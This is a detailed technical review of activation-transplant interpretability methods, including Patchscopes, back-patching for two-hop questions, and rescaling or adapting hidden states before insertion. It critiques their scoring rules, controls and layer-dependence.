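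This is placeholder contamination, which arises after the first generated token. At the placeholder's position, the model outputs a colon, as the pattern in the prompt requires. To generate the next word, it processes the colon through all its layers, and the colon's position attends to the placeholder for the subject to describe. If the insertion was after layer 7, the first seven blocks use the original states of x, and only later blocks use the inserted state for Paris Hilton. By then the model may already have selected a description of x. If the insertion was after layer 1, only the first block uses the original state.

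The layer at which contamination appears varies. The description of "Dwayne Johnson" also fails from layer 7, while that of "James Bond" stays correct until layer 10, where it becomes "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series". "Queen Victoria" is still described correctly at layer 10. The examples printed for Pythia 12B show no contamination in the first ten layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not know why some models are more susceptible, and they did not count how often contamination occurs.

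It is therefore unclear how much of the average decline after layer 5 is due to the placeholder. In a same-layer experiment, moving up one layer changes the state's content, because the state has passed through another block. It also leaves one fewer block to process the state after insertion and adds one more layer of the placeholder's own states below it. Any of these changes could lower the score. The Paris Hilton case is more informative than the average because its source prompt contains nothing about placeholders, so that description must come from the inspection prompt. A direct test would keep the source at layer 6, where the name decodes correctly, and raise only the target layer.

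Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggested inserting states at several layers at once to reduce contamination. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used a very similar method in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B a prompt asking for the definition of one word and, after every block, replaced that word's state with a different word's state from the same depth, so only the original word's embedding remained. The model's definitions of the inserted word were at least as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when prompted with the word directly. The method also worked in other models, but they did not compare it with insertion at a single layer, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

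Another possible remedy is to use a different placeholder. In experiments with toy tasks, *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) found that the exact token made little difference, as long as it was neutral and always tokenised the same way. Moving the insertion away from the placeholder's position consistently lowered accuracy. These experiments inserted a combination of many activations and did not ask the model for a description, so they are only weak evidence about contamination.

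### Getting the information to the output position

Chen and colleagues' inspection prompt starts with a placeholder repeated five times, followed by a request to summarise the message. They replace the states at all five placeholders with the copied state. The model doesn't predict any word of the answer at these positions, so attention has to carry the information from them to the end of the prompt.

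They tested different target layers on the TextWorld questions and averaged the results over source layers. Targets below layer 20, the first quarter of the model, generally gave higher accuracy. Their default target is layer 3. They suggest that information inserted late cannot reach the last token in time to affect the output. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also had the most success with early-to-middle target layers when they used transplants to correct answers to two-step questions, and with early target layers when they moved states between two models.

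Chen and colleagues did not test their explanation, but the translation experiments by Dumas and colleagues support it. Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a prompt that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. At every layer from a chosen one upward, they replaced the state at the last token of "lemon" with the state for "book" from another translation prompt. The model output the Chinese word for "book" when the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15, and the word for "lemon" when it started later. By about layer 16, the output position had stopped attending to the word, so changing the word's state had no effect.

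Dumas and colleagues also replaced a single state at the output position, with the opposite result. Inserting the state below about layer 16 left the answer as "lemon", while inserting it above that layer changed the answer to "book". The best target layer therefore depends on where the placeholder is. A state that other positions have to read must be inserted before the layers where they read it. At the output position, a state from a late layer can work because it already contains the answer.

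*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a similar limit for same-layer insertion, in a model that has to choose the correct description for a name. The experiment swapped the name for another, then copied the original name's states into the changed prompt. This restored 93% of the model's preference for the correct description at layer 12, 56% at layer 16, 17% at layer 20 and none at layer 24. By then, other tokens already held the information from the name. The states were inserted at the same layer they came from, in a nearly identical prompt, so a mismatch of length or direction cannot explain why late insertion failed.

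Early insertion can also fail. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studied how audio language models recall sounds over several turns of conversation. It replaced the last token's state in a failed run with the last token's state from a successful run that had the same correct answer. The source layer was always the one from which a linear classifier could best decode the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, insertion at that layer or up to four layers above it corrected many failures. Insertion eight layers below it raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points.

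The comparison does not show that acoustic information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers, as the paper concludes, because the inserted state came from the same layer every time and only the target changed. More likely, the state's information was lost in the extra layers it passed through after early insertion. In those layers, the last position continued to attend to the failed run's own context, which had produced the wrong answer. The state may also have had the wrong length or direction for an earlier layer. Inspection prompts such as the one in *SelfIE* contain no competing answer, which could be why early insertion works better there.

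These later studies support the finding that inserting a state at a late layer fails when other positions still have to get information from it. However, they test only part of the range of layer pairs that Ghandeharioun and colleagues covered, so the exact layers found for GPT-J may not apply to newer models.

### Counting success at any target layer

The overall accuracy figures in *Patchscopes* count success at any target layer, unlike the pair-by-pair results. Li and colleagues' figure of 38% does the same. By this rule, GPT-J identified chief executives 47.8% of the time, averaged over source layers, while a linear classifier trained on the states scored 5.0%. The transplant was significantly better than the classifier on six of the 12 kinds of question, but it had 28 attempts per state, compared with one for the classifier.

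If each attempt has an independent probability p of containing the right answer by chance, the probability that at least one of n attempts does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B had an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would do so about 28% of the time. Attempts at neighbouring layers often produce similar text, so the true inflation is smaller. Even so, the any-layer score is an upper bound on what a researcher could achieve with a fixed target layer, because the method does not identify which of the 32 answers is right.

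Li and colleagues report results for Llama-3.1-8B under both rules. The last column below comes from a different method that uses the same layer-15 state. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the source text from this state, then had Llama-3.1-8B answer the question from the reconstruction.

| Question | Any target layer, average of source layers 1–15 | Layer 15 inserted at the first layer | Text reconstructed from layer 15 |
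|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 31% | 11% | 44% |
| Country of a food | 21% | 9% | 25% |
| Athlete's position | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Athlete's sport | 73% | 16% | 49% |
| Company behind a product | 32% | 7% | 39% |
| Constellation of a star | 28% | 6% | 5% |

The average falls from 38% to about 10% when only the transplant from layer 15 into the first layer counts. The scoring rule does not explain the whole drop, since another fixed pair of layers might do better. Answering from the reconstructed text averages about 30%, so the layer-15 state contains much more usable information than this transplant recovers. An unaltered middle-layer state may be a poor fit for the first layer, so a low score for one pair of layers is weak evidence about what the state contains.

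Li and colleagues also measured how well repeated guessing would do. They trained the inspected model on biographies of invented people with randomly assigned attributes, such as a favourite sport. An untrained decoder then tried to name these attributes from the inspected model's states. By the any-layer rule, it scored 24% on favourite sports and 27% on favourite board games. They also asked an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model the same questions 32 times without inserting any state, and it scored 19% on both. Most of the decoder's apparent success could therefore have come from making many attempts at a question with few plausible answers.

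Any-layer scores can also vary a lot between runs. When Li and colleagues ran the transplants one after another instead of in parallel on several processors, the average in the first column rose from 38% to 49%. So a ten-point difference between two layer settings means little unless it recurs in repeated runs.

### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

Li and colleagues used the invented people to test whether the answers came from the inspected model or the decoder. In one version, the attributes originally matched common associations with each name. Someone called Mohammad Aziz, for example, came from Pakistan and liked cricket. They then shuffled the attributes and trained the inspected model on the shuffled ones. If the transplant conveyed what this model had learned, the decoder should have named the shuffled attributes. It named the original ones more often:

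| Attribute | Matches what the inspected model learned | Matches the original association |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite music genre | 10% | 39% |
| Favourite sport | 24% | 41% |
| Favourite board game | 27% | 47% |

Both columns allow the same number of attempts, so the any-layer rule can't explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that the state conveyed the name and the decoder guessed from that name. As with the purple broccoli, though, the inspected model may have had the same associations before its extra training, and its states may still contain them.

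In another version, both the names and the attributes were made-up words, so the decoder could not guess from association. It scored zero on all six attributes, even with every target layer counted. The inspected model had learned the attributes, since it completed sentences about these people with 50–92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But the states that Li and colleagues transplanted may have contained little of this information. They took each state from the sentence "My name is" followed by the name, which does not require the model to retrieve a favourite food. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear classifier trained on layer-15 states scored only 18–38%. An untrained decoder is also unlikely to produce an invented word it has never seen.

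Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that the decoder had learned about the invented people and the inspected model had not. A faithful decoding should have scored near zero, but Patchscopes scored 24–50%. With no more than ten possible answers and 32 attempts, guessing could account for much of this. The rest presumably came from the decoder identifying the name and outputting what it had learned about that person.

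Despite these results, a decoder may still be able to use information specific to the inspected model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to describe how activation patching changes a model's output. Each model explained its own patching results better than the other model did, and both did better than versions without this training. Because the models were trained for the task, this does not establish that an untrained decoder can use the same information.

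## Experiments that return late states to early layers of the same prompt

In back-patching, a researcher records a late state and inserts it at an earlier layer of the same prompt, at the same position. Only the layer changes, whereas a transplant into an inspection prompt also changes the surrounding text and usually the position. Researchers used back-patching to study why models fail questions that combine two facts they know, but it also directly tests whether early layers can use late states.

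### Why two known facts may fail to combine

To answer a two-hop question, a model must first recall an entity and then recall a fact about it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A model can complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly and still get the combined prompt wrong.

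The proposed explanation is that the model completes the first hop too late. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact that the model can recall at layer 10 may be unavailable at layer 25. If a prompt names John Lennon, the early layers process his name directly. In the two-hop prompt, no state represents Lennon until the model has completed the first hop, and by then the state may have passed the layers that hold the fact about his wife.

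To find where each answer forms, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to decode the states at the last token of "Imagine" and at the final token, "is". They found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, almost always in early layers. The final answer appeared at "is" in the middle and upper layers.

The evidence that failures involve a delay is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. The delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity became decodable slightly earlier on the questions the model got wrong.

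Biran and colleagues also report that information usually leaves "Imagine" for the final position earlier in the failed cases, before the first hop is complete. Part of this difference could come from how they measured it. They blocked attention between the two positions and checked whether the output changed. When the model's original answer was correct, they counted only changes to a wrong answer, but when it was incorrect, they counted any change in the generated text. The second criterion is easier to meet, so it could give earlier layers even if the timing were the same.

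Models that answer questions about images provide separate evidence for the hypothesis. Such a model must recognise what a picture shows before recalling facts about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared five of these models with the language models they were built from. The models that had lost much of their factual recall recognised the subject too late to use the layers that recall facts. Performance recovered when the researchers inserted the original language model's state for the subject, which made the subject's identity available earlier.

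### The procedure and its layer map

Back-patching has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the state at one position after the source layer ℓ.
2. Run the same prompt again as far as a lower target layer ℓ\*.
3. Replace the state at the same position with the recorded one, unaltered.
4. Let the computation continue and generate the answer.

If ℓ is 20 and ℓ\* is 8, the state passes through blocks 9 to 20 a second time. Block 9 receives this layer-20 state at the patched position and ordinary layer-8 states at the others.

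Biran and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B. They began with 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example by completing "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono". For each model, they selected 202 to 595 questions where it answered both single-hop questions correctly but the two-hop question incorrectly.

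Back-patching the last token of "Imagine" produced the right answer for 32–66% of these questions, depending on the model. Back-patching the prompt's final token did so for 36–62%, with no steady trend by model size. The final token worked better in all four Llama models, though by only half a percentage point in Llama 3 70B. It worked worse in both Pythia models.

In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at "Imagine" worked best with states from the lower layers, where the first hop takes place, and never worked with high target layers. At the final token, it worked best with states from the upper layers, where the second hop takes place, and again with low target layers. Biran and colleagues suggest that a low target leaves the model more layers to finish the computation and gives the state access to facts stored only in the lower layers.

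Only the final-token results involve moving states from near the top of the model to near the bottom. At "Imagine", many of the successful moves were between lower layers, where states are more likely to be alike.

### How often a given pair of layers works

A question counted as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Biran and colleagues do not state how many pairs they tried. If they tried every target layer earlier than each source layer, a model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 pairs, which is 496 for the 32-layer models and 3,160 for Llama 3 70B. This many attempts can inflate the result, as with scores that count any target layer. If 496 attempts were independent, a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer on each would recover 39% of questions.

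Accidental success is more likely because the model knows both facts. The right answer may already be the second or third most likely output, in which case almost any disturbance could move it into first place. Inserting random vectors of the same norm, or states from unrelated prompts, at the same pairs of layers would measure how often this happens.

The any-pair rule also explains why all the questions that the models had originally answered correctly remained correct after back-patching. A question counts as still correct if just one pair preserves the right answer, and moving a state down by a single layer will often preserve it. The 100% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a typical pair would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that only some pairs work and that the method is not yet practical for answering questions.

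In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) used one fixed pair of layers in Llama 2 7B, moving states from layer 15 to layer 8 at positions that a classifier chose. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, patching raised the share of correct answers from 18.45% to 23.63%. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, reached 27.44%.

The classifier contributed little. It usually selected all but one or two positions for patching, leaving out tokens such as the start-of-text token or a full stop. In effect, the model ran blocks 9 to 15 twice on nearly the whole prompt. The net gain equals about 6% of the questions that Llama 2 7B had originally answered incorrectly, while *Hopping Too Late* recovered 41–42% for the same model by searching over layer pairs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Jan and colleagues did not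 limit their test to questions for which the model could produce both facts. Still, the size of the gap suggests that much of the higher figure depends on choosing a different layer pair for each question.

Jan and colleagues varied the source and target layers in smaller tests with 128 questions. When the target was always five layers below the source, accuracy peaked with sources at layers 10 to 12. In a second test, they started with source layer 16 and target layer 14, then widened the gap by raising the source and lowering the target. Accuracy rose at first and fell slightly at the largest gaps. Because both layers changed together, this test cannot show whether the source or the target mattered.

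### The multi-hop experiment in *Patchscopes*

Before the term "back-patching" existed, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a related method to correct answers to two-hop questions. One question was "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They ran Vicuna 13B on the second part, "the company that created Visual Basic Script", and copied the state at its last token, which should represent Microsoft. They then ran "The current CEO of", replaced the state at "of" with the copied one, and checked whether the next 20 tokens included "Satya Nadella".

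The state therefore moves to a different position, and someone has to know where to divide the question. Back-patching at the final token does not require this knowledge.

Out of 1,104 generated questions, 46 met the requirement that the model know both facts separately. The transplant gave the right answer for 50% of them, compared with 19.57% for plain generation and 35.71% for chain-of-thought prompting. A question counted as correct if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer, which in a 40-layer model allows 1,600 attempts per question, while each baseline had only one.

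The comparison with chain of thought has other weaknesses. The chain-of-thought baseline was also limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room to write out a first step and then the answer. Its score of 35.71% matches no whole number of questions out of 46 but would fit 15 out of 42, so the baseline may come from a slightly different set. Also, 33 of the 46 questions ask for the capital, largest city, language or currency of the country a food comes from. These questions have so few plausible answers that 1,600 attempts could produce a good number of correct ones by luck. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and do not claim that it competes with chain of thought.

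The experiment's results by layer are more useful than its overall result. Inserting at layers 6 to 16 worked best for states from most source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that by later layers the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and can no longer incorporate the company. They also found that pairs with the target layer ℓ\* at or below the source layer ℓ succeeded more often on average.

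That second finding could follow entirely from the first. Among the 820 pairs with ℓ\* at or below ℓ, 40% have a target between layers 6 and 16, compared with only 14% of the other 780 pairs. Pairs that move a state downward would therefore do better on average even if the source layer made no difference. Showing an advantage for moving downward would require holding the target layer fixed and comparing sources above and below it.

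### Extra computation or better timing

A back-patched state goes through some blocks twice, and the extra processing could help regardless of which layers do it. Two studies tried to separate this effect from the benefit of having the right information earlier.

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) studies errors in which a model ignores context. A prompt mentions a fishing rod and a bank, adds some unrelated sentences, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. In Gemma 2 9B, the words of the question attend to "bank" mostly in the middle layers, and the answer is readable at the final position by about layer 20. Blocking attention to the fishing rod lowers accuracy only when it is done in roughly the first half of the model. If the state at "bank" comes to represent a riverbank after that, the change comes too late to affect the answer.

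Lepori and colleagues found that back-patching raised accuracy on all three of their datasets, which covered ambiguous words, capital cities that the prompt had renamed, and the gender of people in various professions. A control they call frozen back-patching gave similar results. They conclude that the order in which the model combines information matters here, and that additional computation does not explain the gain.

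*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) used one setting for all questions of a given type, a much stricter test than a separate search for every question. It tested three models that accept images: Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. These models often do better when a task comes as text than as a picture, and their states for images resemble those for equivalent text only in later layers. The researchers therefore moved the late states of all image tokens to earlier layers, in windows of one, three or five consecutive layers. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average over five tasks, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of image understanding, the gains were 3.2 to 4.6 points.

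The reported results use the best setting for each model and task, so some of the gain reflects selection. But the same setting was used for hundreds of questions, so luck on individual questions would mostly average out.

To control for added computation, the researchers back-patched the text versions of the same tasks. Text already has text-like states, so any improvement on text should come from the extra computation. The gain was smaller for text in about 79% of cases. However, the models had much less room to improve on some of the text tasks. All three scored 97–99% on sentiment analysis in text form, and Qwen2-7B-VL and Gemma-3-12B scored 99% on arithmetic. The control therefore can't rule out that extra computation helps more with images because the models make more errors on them.

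The best distance between source and target layers varied widely in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. In Qwen2-7B-VL, the best moves covered 3 to 10 layers, such as from layer 18 to layer 15. In Gemma-3-12B, they covered 10 to 31 layers, including a move from layer 36 to layer 5 for counting objects. So a single long move without any rescaling can help on average over a whole task, at least in some models.

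When the back-patch was repeated, accuracy fell after the first one and kept falling with each further one in all but one combination of model and task. The paper attributes this to states becoming increasingly unlike those the weights were trained on. Growth in norm plausibly contributes, because each pass adds another set of block outputs to a vector that already contains the previous set. Repeated back-patching would also change the vector's direction, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

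### How an early layer can use a state that is too long

If norms grow with depth, a back-patched state's norm is too large for its target layer. This should do little harm at the "Imagine" token, because the model normalises the state before later positions attend to it.

The final token is a harder case because the prompt has no later positions to read the state, and the state's excess norm weakens the effect of each block's output on it. In the Llama models, back-patching the final token still recovered at least as many questions as back-patching "Imagine". Perhaps the blocks only had to change the late state slightly because it already contained most of the answer. Biran and colleagues inserted every state unaltered, so their results do not show whether norm matching would have recovered more questions or fewer.

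The state's direction could still be a problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates that the bridge entity's state may have the wrong form for a second lookup. On this hypothesis, training on "The performer of Imagine is" favours a state that produces the output "John Lennon", while recalling his wife requires a state that works as an input. Moving the output-like state to an earlier layer would pass it through the right weights, but those weights might not respond to it.

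Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the problem in an eight-layer model they trained from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every fact separately but saw only some in two-hop combinations. It could answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact belonged to the group used in combinations. The bridge entity had formed by layer 5, so the first hop was not the obstacle.

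The difference was in the upper layers. For a fact learned only on its own, the lower layers had already found the answer, and a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced the rest of the computation almost perfectly. The upper layers had therefore learned to pass on an answer but not to look one up. Zhang and colleagues then trained only these layers on the missing facts, presented as pairs of hidden states, and two-hop accuracy improved substantially even though this training included no two-hop questions. In this small model, at least, two-hop reasoning failed because the upper layers could not recall the second fact, as the explanation in *Hopping Too Late* requires.

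Their other remedy resembles a permanent form of back-patching. They made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so states from the first pass go through the same weights a second time. This model answered all types of two-hop questions in the test. But its early layers had trained on late states from the start, so the result does not show that an ordinary model's early layers can use such states unaltered.

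Back attention, a method from 2025, adds a trained path that lets lower layers use states from higher ones. It addresses cases where the model answers with the bridge entity, "John Lennon" in the example above. In these cases, high-layer information from the first hop reaches the final position after the layers that could turn it into the second answer, and it strengthens the bridge entity more than that answer. A trained path can learn to convert late states into a form that suits the lower layers, which back-patching cannot do.

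### Back-patching as a remedy for weak early recall

All these explanations assume that the model completes the hops in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They used Patchscopes to decode states from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four hops. They could often decode the final answer at the last token from an earlier layer than the first bridge entity at the subject's position. Among the Llama 3 questions for which they could decode both, this happened in 37% of those with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four.

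They propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. Back-patching would then compensate for weak early recall, because inserting a late state at an early layer makes the early layers more likely to include the right answer among the facts they recall.

The averages support this account less strongly than the percentages do. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-hop question first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. For two-hop questions, the kind used in *Hopping Too Late*, the bridge entity came first, as expected, at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the final answer on average for every number of hops. The method also records the first layer at which any decoding attempt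 names the entity, so a common answer such as a country can appear early by chance. When Liu and colleagues filtered out outputs that had little to do with the question, the final answer to four-hop questions in Llama 3 still appeared before the first bridge entity on average, although one filter reduced the difference to less than 0.2 layers.

They also compared the vectors that enter GPT-J's feed-forward parts and found that vectors from different layers were much less similar than vectors from the same layer. They attribute this to mismatched representations and made their other comparisons only within layers. This result matters for transplants in general. Back-patching, for example, depends on early layers responding usefully to states from a mismatched layer.

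Liu and colleagues did not run back-patching themselves. Both accounts predict that it should help, but they differ on which questions it should help most. If the first hop finishes too late, back-patching at "Imagine" should mainly recover questions whose bridge entity becomes decodable at an unusually high layer. If early recall is weak, recovery should depend more on how weakly the early layers represent the final answer at the last token. Sorting the recovered questions by these two measurements, with one pair of layers fixed in advance, would help decide between the accounts.

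## Experiments that rescale or transform the state before insertion

If a copied state does not fit its target layer, a researcher can alter it before inserting it. The methods range from multiplying the vector by one number to multiplying it by a matrix with millions of trained entries. Some change only the vector's length and others also change its direction, so comparing their results suggests how much a mismatch in each matters.

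### The corrections, from simplest to most flexible

In the formulas below, v is the copied vector, h is the state already at the placeholder, and d is the number of coordinates in each.

| Correction | What enters the target layer | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | v | 0 |
| Multiply by a constant | c·v | 0 or 1 |
| Normalise, then multiply by a constant | s·v/‖v‖ | 0 or 1 |
| Match the norm and replace | ‖h‖·v/‖v‖ | 0 |
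| Match the norm and add | h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖ | 0 |
| Scale and add a learned bias | α·v + b | d + 1 |
| Apply a full matrix and add a bias | W·v + b | d² + d |

In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, a scale and a bias have 4,097 trained parameters in total, while a matrix and a bias have 16.8 million.

Multiplying copied states by a constant preserves their relative lengths, so a constant that suits most positions would still leave a first-token outlier far too long. Normalising first gives every state the same length. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) scales each state to length 1, multiplies it by a fixed constant and puts it in place of a token's embedding. Norm matching instead gives each state the length of h, the usual length at that layer and position. As long as the state replaces h, none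 of these methods changes its direction.

Adding a learned bias to v changes its direction by pulling every vector towards the same point, whereas a matrix can turn each vector differently. Normalising v also discards any information its length contained. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the inspected model supplies only a direction under norm-matched addition.

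### What norm-matched addition does to the direction

When v is at right angles to h, the sum is 1.41 times as long as h and points halfway between the two, so its cosine similarity with v is only 0.71.

A strength α can shift the balance:

h′ = h + α·‖h‖·v/‖v‖

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this form for steering, which means adding a vector to change what a model does. When v and h are at right angles, the length and the cosine follow from Pythagoras:

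‖h′‖ = ‖h‖·√(1 + α²)

cos(h′, v) = α/√(1 + α²)

At double strength the cosine rises to 0.89, and the sum is 2.24 times as long as h.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that doubling the strength in a fine-tuned decoder gave a small overall gain, but raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. The paper suggests that language models rarely base a whole answer on one token, and that a longer vector helps overcome this. The formulas allow two explanations for the gain. Doubling raises v's share of the squared length from 50% to 80%, so the decoder receives a cleaner direction. It also makes the state longer than is typical for its layer, so later blocks alter it less.

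### Choosing a length for a direction that has none

Sparse autoencoder features are good for testing the effect of vector length because they have no fixed length. An active feature contributes its decoder direction to the hidden state in an amount that depends on the text, so anyone who inserts the direction by itself has to choose a length.

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the layer 2 state at X with an SAE feature's decoder direction multiplied by a scale. The explanations contradicted one another at low scales and became generic at high scales (for example, "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific"). The useful range between them varied by feature.

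Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that at low scales the signal is too weak for the model to detect, and that the best scale can depend on the norm of the residual stream. This does not explain why two features inserted at the same layer need different scales. A likely reason is that some directions trigger larger updates than others, and need a larger scale to persist through them. At that same scale, the model would barely process a direction that triggers small updates. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not measure the updates, so this explanation remains a guess.

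They looked for signs of a good scale that they could measure without knowing the right answer. One is self-similarity, the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the layer-16 state at the last token of the prompt. If the feature influences the answer, that state should contain some trace of it. But self-similarity keeps rising after the explanations have become generic, so the scale that maximizes it is not the best one.

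Their other measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. Entropy often has a local minimum at scales of 30 to 50, near the best explanation, and rises as the explanations become generic. Its lowest value overall usually lies at smaller scales, and sometimes at zero, where the feature has no influence at all. They therefore normalised both measures and combined them, with a weight w that they did not tune extensively:

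composite(s) = w · self-similarity(s) − (1 − w) · entropy(s)

The composite put the best scale among its top three much more often than either measure did alone.

To test the method, they generated explanations at 32 scales between 0 and 200 for half the features of a layer-6 autoencoder and discarded those with low self-similarity. Llama 70B then judged whether the explanations agreed with existing automatic labels. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 explanations and about 54% with the composite's top three. The selection did no visible harm, but the small rise probably means that the judge had fewer wrong explanations to consider, since the top three can't contain a correct explanation that the full set lacks.

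Kharlapenko and colleagues checked by hand 100 cases in which the explanation disagreed with the label. By a lenient standard, only the explanation was right in 33 cases and only the label in 9. By a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The labels are a weak benchmark because GPT-3.5 wrote each one from a few examples. In 5 cases by the lenient standard and 10 by the stricter one, the model had produced a correct explanation at some scale, but the composite did not rank it in the top three.

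Some failures have little to do with scale. One feature is active on words beginning with "Char", and its explanations included "a give or gift", presumably from "charity". A prompt that asked the model to repeat X rather than define it worked better for features like this.

A language model can also choose the scale. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) has a grader model pick whichever of 30 scales produces the largest set of coherent tokens. The choices of three graders correlated only moderately (0.46 to 0.65), and no grader showed a clear bias towards larger or smaller scales. Either the graders are unreliable or several scales are about equally good for many vectors.

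### Learning the correction from labelled vectors

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) trained the correction instead of searching for it. They kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct frozen and trained a small adapter. The adapter takes a vector of length 1, and its output replaces the placeholder's embedding in a prompt that asks what the placeholder means. Training adjusts the adapter so that the model gives a higher probability to a known description of the vector.

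The experiments used two kinds of vectors. The first were decoder directions of sparse autoencoder features, each with an automatic label. The second were topic vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, each with about 17 descriptions. A topic vector was the state at layer 19 for the prompt "Tell me about [topic]", minus the average over all topics.

The table gives the loss on vectors held out from the adapter's training. The feature column is for layer-19 features from Llama Scope, a collection of autoencoders. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each token of the description. A loss of 4.83 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8% per token, and a loss of 1.79 to about 17%.

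| Adapter | Trained numbers | Loss on features | Loss on topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scale | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Scale, bias and rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

Every vector had already been normalised, so "None" does not mean a raw hidden state. On features, using one learned length for all vectors lowered the loss by 0.29, and adding the bias lowered it by a further 2.75.

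A low-rank matrix responds to only a few directions of its input. The rank-64 matrix in the table adds its output to a scaled copy of the original vector. With a rank-4 matrix, including this copy reduced the loss on features from 2.00 to 1.69. A direction from layer 19 is therefore somewhat useful at the embedding layer even without rotation, which favours the hypothesis in *SelfIE* that layers share a representation. At rank 256, the copy reduced the loss by only 0.02, because a matrix of that rank can pass on much more of the original direction.

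### Why the full matrix fails on features and works on topics

The full matrix overfit on features. Its loss fell to 0.64 on the training vectors but ended at 1.74 on new ones. Even with early stopping, it would have done worse than a low-rank adapter that kept the scaled copy. After one pass through the data, the loss on new vectors was 1.69 for the full matrix and 1.66 for the adapter, which continued to improve for two more passes.

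The full matrix did best on topics. Pepper and colleagues embedded each generated description and searched for the nearest of about 50,000 topics. The nearest topic was the right one 82.9% of the time with the full matrix and 0.04% of the time without an adapter.

They attribute the difference to the number of dimensions that the vectors occupy. About 200 dimensions contain over 90% of the variance of the topic vectors, whereas the features spread over nearly all 4,096. A matrix that receives inputs from only 200 dimensions has about 200 × 4,096, or 820,000, entries that matter. With features, all 16.8 million entries matter, which is enough to store something close to a lookup table of the training labels.

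Topics also had many more descriptions per vector than features did, so Pepper and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference. The full matrix still kept improving on new topics when each topic had only one description. It still overfitted when each feature had six paraphrased labels, with its lowest loss about 36% of the way through the first pass. The number of labels is therefore not the cause, but their quality could still be part of it. Automatic feature labels are often vague or wrong, and paraphrasing a wrong label doesn't correct it, so a flexible adapter would still have errors to memorise.

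### Transfer between datasets and layers

The more flexible adapters generally did worse on vectors of a different kind from those in training. For features, Llama writes short conversations to match the generated description, and the hit rate is the share of them in which the feature becomes active. For topics, the measure is how often the nearest topic is the right one. Every method had six attempts per vector, at different lengths. Goodfire is a second source of features for the same model.

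| Adapter | Trained on | Llama Scope features | Goodfire features | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Scale and bias | Llama Scope | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| Scale, bias and low-rank matrix | Llama Scope | 44.6% | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| Scale and bias | Topics | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Full matrix | Topics | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |

The full matrix trained on topics was worse at reading features than no adapter. Presumably, it learned to convert the 200 or so dimensions that the topics use but distorts the others. A scale and a bias treat all directions alike, so they cannot fail this way.

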